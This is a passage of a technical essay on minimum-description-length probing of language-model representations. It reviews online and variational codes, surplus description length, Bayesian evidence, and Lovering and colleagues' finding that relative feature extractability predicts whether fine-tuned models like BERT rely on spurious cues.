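With the *online code*, also called the prequential code, the sender transmits no weights at all. The two sides agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting point and its training procedure, and they divide the labels into blocks ending at t₁, t₂ and so on up to n. The sender transmits the first block with the no-learning code. Both sides train a probe on that block and get identical weights, and the sender uses this probe to encode the second block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until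 the last block. The total is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

where the sum runs over the blocks after the first and θᵢ stands for the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels. The sender encodes each label before the probe has trained on it, so memorising old labels only shortens the message if it helps with new ones.

Suppose there are 1,600 labels, half of them 1 and half 0, and two features A and B with the following losses.

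| Labels sent | Labels trained on | A, bits per label | A, cost | B, bits per label | B, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.02 | 16 | 0.02 | 16 |
| Total | | | 186 | | 571 |

The no-learning code takes 1,600 bits, so the compression is 8.6 for A and 2.8 for B. An ordinary probe trained once on 800 labels would make the two features look equally easy to read, with a loss of 0.02 bits for both. Their description lengths differ by a factor of three because the probe needs only a few hundred labels to learn A well but is still poor at B after 400. If A were word overlap and B were who followed whom, the ordinary probe would miss this difference.

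Description length, as measured by the online code, is the area under a learning curve that plots loss against the number of training examples, up to a chosen dataset size. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses this curve to compare several measures. An ordinary probe's score is the height of the curve at one dataset size, and mutual information depends on the height the curve approaches with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible probe. For BERT's vectors, description length is the probe's estimation error summed over the course of learning.

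Part of the total comes from learning the probe. In the example, a probe with the final loss of 0.02 bits per label would encode all 1,600 labels in 32 bits if the receiver already had it. That leaves 154 bits for learning A and 539 for learning B. Voita and Titov interpret this remainder as the number of bits needed to describe the model, and recent theory supports them. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the remainder is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights, measured relative to the distribution of weights that the training procedure tends to produce. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) adds that the online code needs no explicit penalty for model size, which is convenient for fine-tuned networks because their number of weights is a poor guide to complexity.

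### Experiments on ELMo

Voita and Titov first tested both codes on the part-of-speech task and control task that Hewitt and Liang had used. They kept the probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which Hewitt and Liang had found distinguished poorly between the tasks. In the table below, layer 0 is ELMo's context-free input layer, and each cell gives the real task first and the control task second. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

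| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This makes sense, since a context-free vector identifies the word, which is all that the control task requires. But the random tags have a much longer code, 302 against 173 in the online version. The probe can learn the random tags, but only from a great many examples. Pruning during training also leaves a larger probe for random tags, with 214 and 137 units in its upper parts, compared with 33 and 49 for real tags.

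Description length passes the control task, which is a fair test of whether a measure penalises memorisation. But the test is easy, because random tags have no pattern beyond word identity. A spurious feature such as word overlap is a real pattern, and these results don't show how precisely description length can compare two real patterns.

In an appendix, Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. Description length gave more consistent rankings than accuracy. At layer 0, the control task had higher accuracy with eight of the ten probes and a longer code with all ten. On real tags, accuracy was sometimes higher for ELMo's layer 1 and sometimes for layer 2, depending on the random seed, but layer 1 always had the shorter code.

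At layer 0, the control code, for random tags, was longer than the code for real tags with every probe, but how much longer varied. The online code for real tags stayed between 163,000 and 173,000 bits, while the control code ranged from 275,000 to 438,000, or 1.7 to 2.7 times as long. The smallest probes had the longest control codes, presumably because 50 units are too few to hold a large table of words. Probe settings therefore matter if a researcher needs the ratio between the codes, as Lovering and colleagues do. Voita and Titov's conclusion that there is no need to search for the right settings holds if the researcher only wants to know which code is shorter.

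### Trained and untrained networks

The second set of experiments uses seven tasks from the edge-probing suite, including semantic roles and coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), to compare ELMo with a copy in which random matrices replace all the weights above layer 0. On semantic roles, first-layer accuracy was 91.9% for trained ELMo and 84.4% for the random copy. The code lengths for three of the tasks, again in thousands of bits, were as follows.

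| Task | Code | Layer 0 | Trained layer 1 | Random layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | variational | 483 | 209 | 273 |
| Part of speech | online | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Semantic roles | variational | 411 | 228 | 306 |
| Semantic roles | online | 381 | 212 | 365 |
| Coreference | variational | 57.4 | 50.3 | 54.5 |
| Coreference | online | 60 | 51 | 65 |

Trained ELMo has the shorter code in every row. Mutual information could not have shown this difference.

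Voita and Titov report that the variational and online codes agree, which they find somewhat surprising because Blier and Ollivier had found the variational code much worse than the online one on images. The two codes nearly always put representations in the same order, but the amounts differ a good deal. For semantic roles, the random layer saves 105,000 bits over layer 0 by the variational code and only 16,000 by the online code, while the trained layer saves 183,000 and 169,000. A random network therefore provides more than half of ELMo's benefit by the variational code, but about a tenth by the online code. On coreference at layer 2, even the order changes. The variational code is shorter for the random network (54,300 bits against 56,800), and the online code is shorter for the trained one (55,000 against 65,000).

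It is hard to say which code is right. The online code seems more relevant to reliance, because fine-tuning also learns from a limited number of examples and has no explicit penalty for the description length of its weights. It is also easier to compute, since it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

### What the number depends on

Description length depends on how many labels the researcher has. Whitney and colleagues measured it for ELMo's layers on part-of-speech tagging with two dataset sizes. With 461 examples, the context-free layer had the shortest code, at 1,276 bits against 1,456 for layer 1 and 1,468 for layer 2 (converted from nats). With 474,838 examples, it had the longest, at 133,000 bits against 76,000 and 94,000. Context-free vectors are quick to learn from but leave some tags ambiguous, and with more data the ambiguity adds more bits than the quick learning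 saves.

They also give a theoretical case in which the ranking of two representations must change as the number of labels grows. The label is the parity of a fixed subset of d bits. One representation contains all d bits, and the other contains only a copy of the label, flipped at random with some probability. Suppose d is 100 and the flip probability is 0.1. With the noisy copy, each label takes 0.47 bits to encode, however many labels there are. With the raw bits, an ideal learner needs 1 bit for each of the first 100 independent examples and none after that, because it can then solve for the subset exactly. The noisy copy therefore gives the shorter code up to 213 labels and the longer code beyond that.

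This problem is milder in a study of reliance, because the study compares two features in the same representation with the same number of labels for each, but it remains. If the dataset in the worked example grew to 16,000 labels and the loss stayed at 0.02 bits, the extra labels would add 288 bits to each feature's description length. The totals would be 474 and 859 bits, and the ratio would fall from 3.1 to 1.8, although the features hadn't changed. As long as both features have the same final loss above zero, the ratio approaches 1 as the dataset grows.

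Whitney and colleagues propose to fix a target loss ε and count only the loss above it:

SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

Here L(i) is the expected loss after training on i examples, and SDL stands for *surplus description length*. Once the probe reaches the target loss ε, more data does not increase the SDL. With ε = 0.02, the worked example gives 154 bits for A and 539 for B at either dataset size. If the probe never reaches the target, the method gives only a lower bound. That happened for all of ELMo's layers with 461 examples, so a researcher using SDL would not have chosen the context-free layer too early. However, someone has to choose ε, and the choice affects the comparison. With ε = 0.10, the same example gives 110 and 475 bits, and the ratio of B to A rises from 3.5 to 4.3.

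The codelength also depends on the block sizes. Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the data, roughly doubling up to 100%. If the first block in the worked example had 400 labels instead of 100, it would take 400 bits for both features, and the totals would be 436 and 616. Most of the difference between A and B comes from the first few hundred labels, so a large first block hides it. Very small blocks can also be a problem. One of the seven edge-probing tasks has 6,851 training examples and 19 labels, so its first probe is trained on about seven examples. On layer 0 of that task, the online code was 38% longer than the variational one. The order of the examples also affects the codelength, especially in small datasets, and Whitney and colleagues average over several random samples to reduce this effect.

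A description length can even exceed the number of bits needed to send the labels without any learning. In another of their experiments, on recognising handwritten digits, sending 60 labels given the raw pixels took 213 bits, compared with 60 × log₂ 10 = 199 bits without learning. By the end, the probe's loss was 2.2 bits per label, better than the 3.3 bits from guessing uniformly. The excess must therefore come from earlier predictions, when the probe had trained on only a handful of digits and made confident but wrong predictions.

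Grünwald and Roos describe the extreme case, in which a predictor estimates how common a feature is from its frequency so far. If the first sentence has the feature, the predictor gives a probability of zero to the feature being absent, and the code becomes infinitely long if the second sentence lacks it. They fix this by adding half a count to both presence and absence. The predictor then gives absence a probability of 1/4, and encoding the second label takes 2 bits. A neural probe needs a similar safeguard against overconfidence, from regularisation or early stopping, before the code lengths for the first blocks mean much.

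Compression can overstate how easily a rare feature is extracted. If a feature is present in a tenth of sentences, a sender who knows only that frequency needs 0.47 bits per label, which is a compression of 2.1 without using the vectors. Voita and Titov mention frequency as an alternative baseline but report compression against the uniform code. Comparisons between features are therefore safest when both are equally common, as in the worked example.

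### Bayesian evidence as an alternative

All of these numbers depend on a probe and a training procedure. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that researchers should let each representation have the probe that suits it best. They score a representation R and a probe design P by the *Bayesian evidence*, which is the probability that the pair gives to all the labels before any training:

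p(y | R, P) = ∫ p(y | θ, R) p(θ | P) dθ

The integral averages the probability of the labels over all the weights θ that the design allows, weighted by a prior. A design that is too simple gives the labels a low probability whatever its weights. One that is too flexible spreads its probability over many possible labellings, so it assigns little to the actual one.

The evidence is closely related to description length. The probability of a whole sequence of labels is the product of each label's probability given the earlier ones, so

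−log₂ p(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The right-hand side is an online code with blocks of one label. Each prediction averages over all plausible weights, whereas Voita and Titov's version uses a single trained probe. Averaging makes the order of the examples irrelevant and removes the need to choose block sizes. It also guards against overconfidence early on, and the half-count rule is the Bayesian prediction under a standard prior. The variational code gives an upper bound on the same quantity.

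Immer and colleagues applied the method to 28 tasks, choosing among linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers. Pre-trained representations always scored higher than random ones. On the word-level and grammatical tasks, linear probes were seldom the best choice except for random vectors, where the probe could do no better than pick the most common label. Even linear probes could overfit. On German tasks with BERT, a linear probe with too little regularisation had a much higher loss on test data than on training data. Context-free fastText vectors scored higher than multilingual BERT on verb tense, and on all the word-level tasks in Turkish.

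This is a better way to compare representations than a fixed probe, and it answers the objection that a researcher can get a different result by picking another probe. It is less clearly better for studying reliance. The evidence still depends on the number of labels and on the prior. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural probe, so Immer and colleagues use an approximation. Encoding the choice among three architectures would add less than 2 bits to a message, but in one experiment they also tuned a separate regularisation strength for every weight, and the maximised evidence does not account for that freedom. Fine-tuning also does not pick the best architecture for each feature. The target and spurious features compete inside one network, which is a reason to measure both with the same probe.

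### Recent uses

The online code is still used, and not only on internal representations. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) test whether methods that highlight the words behind a model's answer also show whether the model answered from a given passage or from memory. A small classifier predicts the source of the answer from the five highest importance scores, and the online code length, in bits per label, measures how well the highlights support this prediction. They chose the online code because their other measure, an estimate of mutual information, has no control on complexity and overfits easily. The two measures showed similar trends in their results.

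Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply the code directly to spurious features. They model a network as a learner that looks for the shortest total description of its training labels. Let L be the cost of learning to use a feature, and D the extra bits per label that remain because the feature predicts imperfectly. With N training examples, the total for each feature is L + N × D. A spurious feature usually has a low L and a higher D, so it wins when data is scarce. The learner switches to the target feature when

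N > (L_t − L_s) / (D_s − D_t)

In the worked example, learning the spurious feature takes 154 bits and learning the target feature takes 539. If using the spurious feature adds 0.1 bits of loss per label, the switch would come at 3,850 examples.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to decide whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5 and the digit's colour was a spurious cue. To estimate L for one feature, they shuffled all the others and measured the online code. They then trained networks on datasets of different sizes and recorded the size at which the networks switched from relying on one feature to relying on another. They varied how well the features predicted the label, and in a second scenario they added a complex watermark that networks could eventually rely on instead of the digit's shape. Across all these settings, the predicted and observed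 switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

This is good evidence that, at least in a simple setting, an online code can measure the difficulty of learning each feature, which determines which of two features a network uses. The networks started from random weights, and the features were cleanly separable. The networks also shifted gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. Marty and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes the more reliable feature easier to learn by the time fine-tuning begins, but their experiments did not include a pre-trained model.

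## Predicting which feature a fine-tuned model will rely on

Lovering and colleagues studied pre-trained models five years before Marty and colleagues. They fine-tuned BERT and other language models on tasks with one target feature t and one spurious feature s, and asked whether the description lengths of t and s predict which feature a model's answers will follow.

### The hypothesis

According to the hypothesis, a model's use of t depends on relative extractability, MDL(s)/MDL(t), and on the evidence against s, measured by the s-only rate. The ratio is above 1 when t is easier to extract than s, and the higher it is, the fewer s-only examples the model should need to follow t. If t takes 100 bits and s takes 200, the ratio is 2, and the model should follow t after seeing few or no s-only examples. If t takes 200 bits and s takes 10, the ratio is 0.05, and the model should need many s-only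 examples before it stops following s.

MNLI contains 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule, which is a smaller share of the training set than the smallest nonzero share of counterexamples in any of the experiments below. Lovering and colleagues also never measured description lengths for overlap or entailment, so they are extrapolating from other tasks when they explain BERT's errors on HANS.

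The final version of the paper says that a model "uses" a feature if its predictions are consistent with that feature, and that this is not a causal claim. Consistent predictions are therefore not enough to show reliance, which is causal.

### A test on sequences of numbers

A target feature is hard to separate from the other features that occur with it in natural text, so Lovering and colleagues began with sequences of 10 symbols from a vocabulary of 50,000. The spurious feature was always the presence of the symbol 2. They used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, without pre-training. In this setup, extractability is how easily the LSTM learns a feature from the raw sequence.

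There were four target features, and the table gives the description lengths in thousands of bits.

| Target feature | MDL(s) | MDL(t) | MDL(s)/MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The symbol 1 occurs in the sequence | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| The sequence begins with a duplicate | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.0024 |
| Two neighbouring symbols are the same | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.0015 |
| The first and last symbols are the same | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.0009 |

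The initial training set had 200,000 sequences, half "both" and half "neither". Lovering and colleagues then replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of these with s-only sequences and trained a new LSTM for each rate. The test set had 1,000 sequences of each of the four kinds, including t-only sequences, which never occurred in training.

When the target was the symbol 1, the LSTM made no errors of any kind at an s-only rate of 0.1% (200 sequences). For the other three targets, the s-only and t-only errors stayed high until s-only sequences made up a large part of the training set. With the hardest target, matching first and last symbols, the LSTM still did not rely on t even at that point.

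These results fit the hypothesis, but they are little more than a comparison of one easy target with three hard ones. The hard targets' ratios are within a factor of three of one another and several hundred times smaller than the easy target's. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that more features with a wider spread would have made the result more solid.

Two of the description lengths are also hard to interpret. Sending 200,000 binary labels without learning takes 200,000 bits, but the code took 242,000 bits for neighbouring duplicates and 398,000 for matching ends. Lovering and colleagues attribute the excess to overfitting in the early blocks of the online code, and that overfitting may depend on the network's settings as much as on the feature.

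An earlier paper from the same group, *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020), gives a reason to suspect this. It used the same four targets and a very similar LSTM. Neighbouring duplicates were again hard to learn, at about 250,000 bits, but matching ends took only about 120,000. The two hardest features therefore swap places between the papers, although the broad distinction between easy and hard targets holds, since the symbol 1 took a few hundred bits in both.

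### What s-only examples can teach

Lovering and colleagues mention in a footnote that all their LSTMs eventually detected t in "both" sequences but not in t-only ones. The reason is visible in the training data. The table shows the label each of four simple rules gives each kind of example. The correct label is 1 when t is present.

| Rule for answering 1 | Both | Neither | S-only | T-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
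| s is present | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |
| t is present | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s and t are both present | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (wrong) |
| s or t is present | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 1 |

Examples that contain the spurious feature s but not the target feature t (s-only examples) contradict the rule "answer positive if s is present", but not the rule "answer positive if both s and t are present". The second rule gives the correct label on every training example, whatever the s-only rate. A network that follows it can therefore have zero error on s-only examples and still depend on s to give a positive answer.

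Jha and colleagues studied this by adding both s-only and t-only sequences, in amounts from 10 to 100,000. In a regression over the 1,191 models they trained, s-only training examples raised accuracy on s-only test sequences (a coefficient of 0.37) but had no significant effect on t-only accuracy (0.03). For neighbouring duplicates, adding s-only sequences, in any number, did not change the t-only error when the training set contained at most 10 t-only sequences. They conclude that counterexamples of one type can make a network unlearn "s, so answer 1" while it keeps "no s, so answer 0", and that researchers who test only on s-only examples will overstate the improvement.

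Adding a small number of counterexamples could even lower s-only accuracy. With up to about 2,000 added t-only sequences, or 1% of the training data, t-only accuracy rose while s-only accuracy stayed flat or fell. Jha and colleagues interpret this as the model switching from one rule based on s to another. All the accuracies improved together only when more counterexamples were added.

Unlike in these datasets, nearly all entailed pairs in MNLI are t-only. The rule "s and t" would fail on most of them, but "s or t" would work almost everywhere except on the 261 counterexamples. BERT's behaviour on HANS looks more like "s or t", so the synthetic experiment reproduces the conflict between the two features but not the exact mistake.

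### A test on English sentences

For the main experiment, Lovering and colleagues generated English sentences from templates covering three constructions and fine-tuned models to label them as grammatical or ungrammatical. They chose this task because linguists can define the target features precisely.

In subject–verb agreement, the verb must match its subject in number, so "the girls are playing" is grammatical and "the girls is playing" is not. Negative polarity items are words like "ever" and "any" that need a suitable context, such as negation, so "no girl ever played" is grammatical and "a girl ever played" is not. In a filler-gap dependency, an earlier word like "what" supplies the missing object of a verb such as "recognize", so "I know what you recognized" is grammatical and "I know that you recognized" is not.

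Each construction was paired with cues that accompanied the grammatical sentences in training. The cues were particular words, sentence length, the grammatical number of a noun and, except for agreement, verb tense. Agreement had one more cue, a match between the verb and the noun right before it. This gave 20 pairs of t and s, with seven for agreement, four for polarity items and nine for filler-gap sentences. Here is one pair from each construction.

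| Target feature | Spurious feature | Both | Neither | S-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verb agrees with its subject | The noun before the verb is singular | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman. | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. |
| "Ever" is in a suitable context | A negation word occurs | No student who was wrong ever resigned. | The student who was wrong ever resigned. | The student who was not wrong ever resigned. |
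| The gap has a filler | The main verb is in the past tense | I knew what he recognized yesterday. | I know that he recognized yesterday. | I knew what he recognized someone yesterday. |

Lovering and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa, T5 (normally a text-to-text model), GPT-2 (which reads from left to right) and an LSTM with context-free GloVe word vectors. Each training set began with 2,000 sentences, half "both" and half "neither". They then introduced s-only sentences at the same seven rates as before, using three random seeds. The lowest nonzero rate, 0.1%, amounts to about two s-only sentences. The test set had 1,000 sentences each of "both", "neither" and s-only, but no t-only sentences.

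### Two ways to score the models

An earlier version of the paper measures how much evidence a model needs. For each pair, it records the lowest s-only rate at which the fine-tuned model's F-score on the test set exceeds 0.99. The F-score combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of grammatical sentences it accepts. A model that follows s perfectly scores 0.67, because it accepts all 1,000 s-only sentences as well as all 1,000 "both" sentences. A model that accepts every "both" sentence can make at most 20 errors and still score above 0.99, so its s-only error is at most 2%.

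A model should need a lower s-only rate when t is easier to extract relative to s, so the hypothesis predicts a negative correlation between relative extractability and the s-only rate needed. Lovering and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the feature pairs on the two measures and ranges from −1 to 1. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5.

Lovering's summary of the work gives correlations of 0.79 for BERT and 0.57 for T5. The signs differ because the final version replaces the s-only rate with the average F-score over all seven rates. A higher F-score is better, so the predicted correlation is now positive. The average also uses more of the data, whereas the lowest sufficient rate can take only seven values, so many of the 20 pairs must tie.

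The final version also leaves out pairs in which a model could not learn one of the features by itself. For the four pre-trained models, 18 of the 20 pairs remained, because two of the spurious features were very hard to learn. These appear to be the noun-number cues in filler-gap sentences, which had codes above 3,000 bits in BERT. Lovering and colleagues dropped the two pairs because an ordinary probe's accuracy might have predicted the outcome for them. They report that accuracy had no predictive power with or without these pairs. The table gives the correlation with relative extractability in each version.

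| Model | Lowest sufficient s-only rate, earlier version | Lowest sufficient s-only rate, final version | Average F-score, all pairs | Average F-score, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.79 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.71 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.55 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.29 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| GloVe LSTM | −0.58 | −0.48 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The correlation is strong for BERT and RoBERTa however it is measured, but for GPT-2 it depends heavily on the measure. In the final version, GPT-2's correlation is −0.29 on one measure, which is not statistically significant, and 0.73 for average F-score, which is in line with the other pre-trained models. The average is probably the better measure, but the GPT-2 result is less secure than the headline figure suggests.

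The GloVe LSTM learned the target feature in isolation for only 11 of the 20 pairs, and most tasks required an s-only rate of 50% whatever the ratio. The outcome therefore varied too little for extractability to predict much. T5 needed more evidence than the other pre-trained models, which Lovering and colleagues think may be due to their setup. They had trouble training T5 to answer in text, as it had in pre-training, so they gave it a linear output layer instead.

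### One construction with two different cues

Two of the agreement pairs show how much the cue matters. Both use the same type of sentence and target feature, but in one the cue is a match between the verb and the nearest noun, and in the other it is a particular word, such as "often", at the start of the sentence. The appendix gives the following description lengths, in bits.

| Model | Nearest noun: MDL(s) | MDL(t) | Ratio | Opening word: MDL(s) | MDL(t) | Ratio |
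|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 305 | 113 | 2.70 | 12 | 150 | 0.08 |
| T5 | 198 | 149 | 1.33 | 85 | 154 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 | 348 | 463 | 0.75 | 14 | 629 | 0.02 |

For BERT, agreement with the subject is easier to learn than agreement with the nearest noun, although a person might think the nearest noun is the shallower cue. Spotting an opening word takes only 12 bits. The hypothesis therefore predicts that BERT will follow the grammatical rule when the competing cue is the nearest noun, but will need many counterexamples when it is an opening word. Lovering and colleagues report this pattern across the feature pairs. When the target feature t was clearly easier to learn than the spurious feature s, models solved the task even if the two always occurred together in training, but when t was much harder, they needed far more sentences containing s without t.

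Whether a cue is easy or hard depends on the model. The nearest-noun pair has a ratio above 1 for BERT and T5 but below 1 for GPT-2, so the hypothesis predicts that GPT-2 will learn a different rule from the same training data, at least when there is little evidence against s.

### Extractability as an inductive bias

An *inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to choose one rule over another when both fit its training data, as they do when s and t always occur together. Lovering and colleagues argue that relative extractability measures this tendency for a pre-trained model.

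Researchers usually check whether a probe beats some baseline, but it is unclear how far above the baseline a score must be before a feature counts as well encoded. On this account, a model encodes a feature sufficiently if the feature is as available as the surface features of the text. If BERT could extract who followed whom as easily as which words a sentence contains, it might need little or no evidence against the overlap rule. Immer and colleagues later went further and argued that the purpose of probing should be to measure inductive bias.

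The pre-trained models could learn nearly all of these features in isolation, so their errors do not come from an inability to represent the target feature t. Lovering and colleagues say that an easy feature can hide a hard one, and that fine-tuning may fail to bring out a useful feature if pre-training has not made it easy enough to extract. Jha and colleagues had earlier concluded from their LSTM experiments that making good features easier to extract might help more than adding counterexamples.

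### Frozen and trainable weights

Most probing, including that in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, keeps the encoder's weights frozen, but Lovering and colleagues' probes updated the entire network. To measure MDL(s), they trained BERT's own layers along with the output layer to distinguish s-only examples from "neither" examples.

Their description length therefore measures how quickly the pre-trained network learns a feature during fine-tuning, not how easily a small classifier can read the feature from BERT's original vectors. If a small change in the lower layers would make a feature easier to read, that feature could have a long code with a frozen probe but a short one with the trainable network.

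Training all the weights is sensible for prediction because fine-tuning does the same. But it weakens the intended connection to probing, since the original puzzle was about features that frozen probes can read. In the experiments, how quickly a network learns each of two features on its own predicts which one it follows when they compete. This does not establish that a frozen probe would have predicted the same thing, and Lovering and colleagues do not discuss the gap.

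To check that the result does not depend on the details of the online code, they replaced description length with the area under the loss curve on validation data. In the earlier version, this measure's correlations with the lowest sufficient s-only rate were −0.64 for BERT, −0.72 for RoBERTa, −0.81 for T5, −0.56 for GPT-2 and close to zero for the GloVe LSTM. The check makes it less likely that the choice of block sizes produced the correlations. It does not address the question of frozen weights, because the area under the loss curve also measures how fast a classifier learns.

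### How the target feature was measured

Lovering and colleagues measured MDL(t) by distinguishing "both" from s-only examples, so that s is present throughout and only t varies. It would be more natural to distinguish t-only from "neither" examples, so that s is absent throughout, but this was usually impossible in the English data. A polarity item such as "ever" is grammatical only near a trigger such as "no", so a grammatical example always contains a word that a model could memorise instead of learning the rule. A grammatical filler-gap sentence always contains both a word like "what" and a gap.

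They compared the two methods on the synthetic data, where t-only sequences are easy to make. The results, in thousands of bits, were as follows.

| Target feature | Both against s-only | T-only against neither |
|---|---|---|
| The symbol 1 occurs | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Begins with a duplicate | 175.74 | 193.92 |
| Neighbouring duplicate | 242.19 | 248.68 |
| First and last match | 397.64 | 607.46 |

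The order is the same, which supports the substitution. The two values in the last row differ by half, but both are above the no-learning code and perhaps should not count for much. Lovering and colleagues concede that they could have made t-only sentences for subject–verb agreement, and that this would have strengthened their case.

A more serious problem, which the paper does not discuss, is that a low MDL(t) comes close to being an early measurement of the outcome it is supposed to predict. The classifier for MDL(t) learns to distinguish "both" sentences from s-only sentences, using the same labels (1 and 0) and the same trainable network as fine-tuning. At an s-only rate of 50%, these two kinds of sentence make up three-quarters of the fine-tuning set, and the test then measures whether the fine-tuned model can tell them apart.

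MDL(t) also depends on the cue. For agreement, it was 113 bits for BERT with the nearest-noun cue and 150 with the opening-word cue, compared with 1,581 and 5,872 for the GloVe LSTM. If MDL(t) measured only how extractable agreement is, changing the cue should have made little difference.

### How much the spurious feature explains alone

This overlap doesn't undermine the result, because MDL(t) mostly isn't responsible for the correlation. The next table uses the earlier version's figures to show how well each description length alone predicts the lowest sufficient s-only rate.

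| Model | MDL(t) alone | MDL(s) alone | MDL(s)/MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| GloVe LSTM | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 |

For RoBERTa, the difficulty of the spurious feature, MDL(s), predicts the outcome almost as well as the ratio does. The difference is also small for GPT-2 and is moderate for BERT. MDL(s) is computed from s-only and "neither" sentences, both of which are ungrammatical, so it has no such overlap with the outcome. This part of the evidence is therefore sound, but it supports a simpler claim than the hypothesis, that models need more counterexamples when the spurious feature is easy to learn.

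The ratio and MDL(s) give similar results because they rank the pairs in nearly the same order. For BERT, their rank correlation across the 20 pairs is 0.93, calculated from the description lengths in the appendix. BERT's MDL(t) varies less than fivefold, from 93 to 443 bits, whereas its MDL(s) ranges from 12 to 319 bits even without the two very hard cues. Most of the variation in the ratio therefore comes from s, so the experiment has limited power to show that t matters too.

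T5 is the exception, the one model where the target feature clearly adds to the prediction. Without the two hard cues, its MDL(s) and MDL(t) both vary by a factor of about 3.5. MDL(s) alone predicts little, and the ratio does much better, as the hypothesis requires. But in the final version, T5's MDL(t) alone has a correlation of 0.81 with the lowest sufficient rate, compared with −0.55 for the ratio, so the target feature predicts better by itself than in combination with s. MDL(t) is also the quantity that overlaps with the outcome.

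Lovering and colleagues say that relative extractability usually explains behaviour better than either description length alone, and their tables support this for most models. The cue's extractability seems to matter a great deal, but the evidence for the exact form of the ratio seems weaker.

### Missing t-only sentences and a small sample

The English test set contained no t-only sentences, so a fine-tuned model could get an F-score above 0.99 by using the rule "s and t", as the LSTMs apparently did on the synthetic data. The test shows that the model no longer treats s as enough for a positive answer, but its answers might still change if s were removed from a grammatical sentence. For many of the pairs, this can't be checked because removing s would make the sentence ungrammatical. Lovering and colleagues describe the lowest sufficient rate as the evidence a model needs to infer that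 t alone predicts the label, but the test does not establish that the model has inferred this.

Twenty pairs is also a small sample. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly −0.93 to −0.59 for BERT's correlation of −0.82, and −0.77 to −0.07 for GPT-2's correlation of −0.50. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the pairs come from only three constructions and reuse a handful of cues, sometimes with an easier and a harder version of the same template.

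The ratio varies between training runs. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), which applies the same method to GPT-2, measured each description length with five random seeds. One of its ratios was 2.06, with a standard deviation of 0.42. Errors of that size would hardly matter for BERT's opening-word cue, where t took over ten times as many bits as s, but they could change the order of pairs with ratios close to 1.

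Each task also had only one deliberate spurious cue, and the proportion of s-only examples varied while t-only examples were absent from training. Lovering and colleagues note that real datasets may have many spurious features. Some of their cues were combinations, since the lexical cue could be any of several words, but this is much simpler than MNLI, where negation, overlap and vocabulary all correlate with the labels at once.

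### Correlation and cause

Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability causes feature use. Something else could cause both. For example, pre-training might make a common construction easy to learn in isolation and also lead the model to rely on it over a competing cue, without the first effect causing the second. The correlations would be the same as if extractability did cause feature use.

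They propose intermediate training, which means training a pre-trained model on another task, chosen to make the target feature easier to extract, before fine-tuning it on the task with the spurious cue. The other task could be parsing, since earlier work suggests that training on it may make grammatical features more extractable in BERT. If MDL(t) fell and the model then needed fewer s-only examples, with the fine-tuning data unchanged, there would be stronger evidence that extractability affects which feature the model relies on. One would also have to check that MDL(s) had stayed the same, because training on parsing could make a cue such as agreement with the nearest noun easier to learn too.

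## Tests of the prediction in other models and training methods

Researchers can test whether extractability causes reliance by changing what a model can extract while keeping the fine-tuning data the same. Varying the amount of pre-training text does this approximately. For *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pre-trained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch on Wikipedia articles and books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base model, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words.

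### Learning a feature and learning to favour it

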